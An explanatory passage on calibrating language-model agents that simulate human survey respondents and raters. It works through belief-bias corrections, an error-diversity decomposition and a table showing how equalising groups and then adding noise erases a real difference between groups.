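If the reference rating for a film is 7, a simulated person with a bias of −3 would rate it 4, and one with a bias of +1 would rate it 8, before noise is added. The second network learns from a fairly small set of real people's answers, which takes far fewer resources than tuning a language model for each person. Lin and colleagues report good results for accuracy and spread in crowdsourced labelling, voting and product ratings.

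A higher temperature can't replace this component. It would scatter everyone's ratings around 7 in much the same way, whereas the belief bias depends on the profile and can also move the average. If people's average rating is 5, the language model's average is 2 points too high. Ignoring noise, any average bias between −4 and 0 brings the simulated average closer to 5, with −2 correcting it exactly, while an average bias of +1 moves it further away. Lin and colleagues prove a fuller version of this condition that includes noise and population size.

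Their analysis also splits the expected error into several parts and subtracts the diversity of the simulated population. This could suggest that more spread always helps, but it doesn't if the spread is random. For squared errors,

error of the average = average individual error − spread around the average

Suppose the right answer is 5 and two agents both say 7. The squared error of their average answer is 4, the average squared error of their individual answers is also 4, and the spread is 0. If random noise changes their answers to 5 and 9, the average individual error rises to 8 and the spread rises to 4. The error of the average answer is still 4, because random spread adds as much to the average individual error as the formula subtracts.

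The belief component can learn only about the kinds of people in its training data. If the data include very few farm labourers, the component has to estimate their beliefs from those of other people. Running the agents on several families of models makes their errors slightly more independent, but it would not supply the missing information about farm labourers.

### When corrections conflict

Two corrections can each reach their target and still make a simulation worse. Suppose two groups of equal size rate an evacuation plan from 0 to 10. People in group A like it less than people in group B, but the agents exaggerate the difference and agree too much within each group. A developer first removes the whole difference between the groups, including the real part, then adds random noise until the total variance matches the human figure.

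| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Agents, uncorrected | 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| After equalising the groups | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| After adding noise | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The agents in the last row pass a test for equal treatment, and their overall average and total variance are both correct. But they no longer show that group A dislikes the plan, which is what an emergency planner would most need to know. The noise can't restore this information because the noise is unrelated to the group a person belongs to. The uncorrected agents at least had the groups in the right order.

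A better correction would adjust the model's answers so that each group's average and variance match those of real people in that group. This requires answers from enough people in each group, which are hardest to get for the small groups that the model has the least information about.

Equal output across groups is still the right target for other tasks. Two applicants with the same record should get equally good job references, whatever the averages for their groups. A developer can't choose one target for a general-purpose assistant, because the same model may write a reference in one conversation and play a survey respondent in the next.
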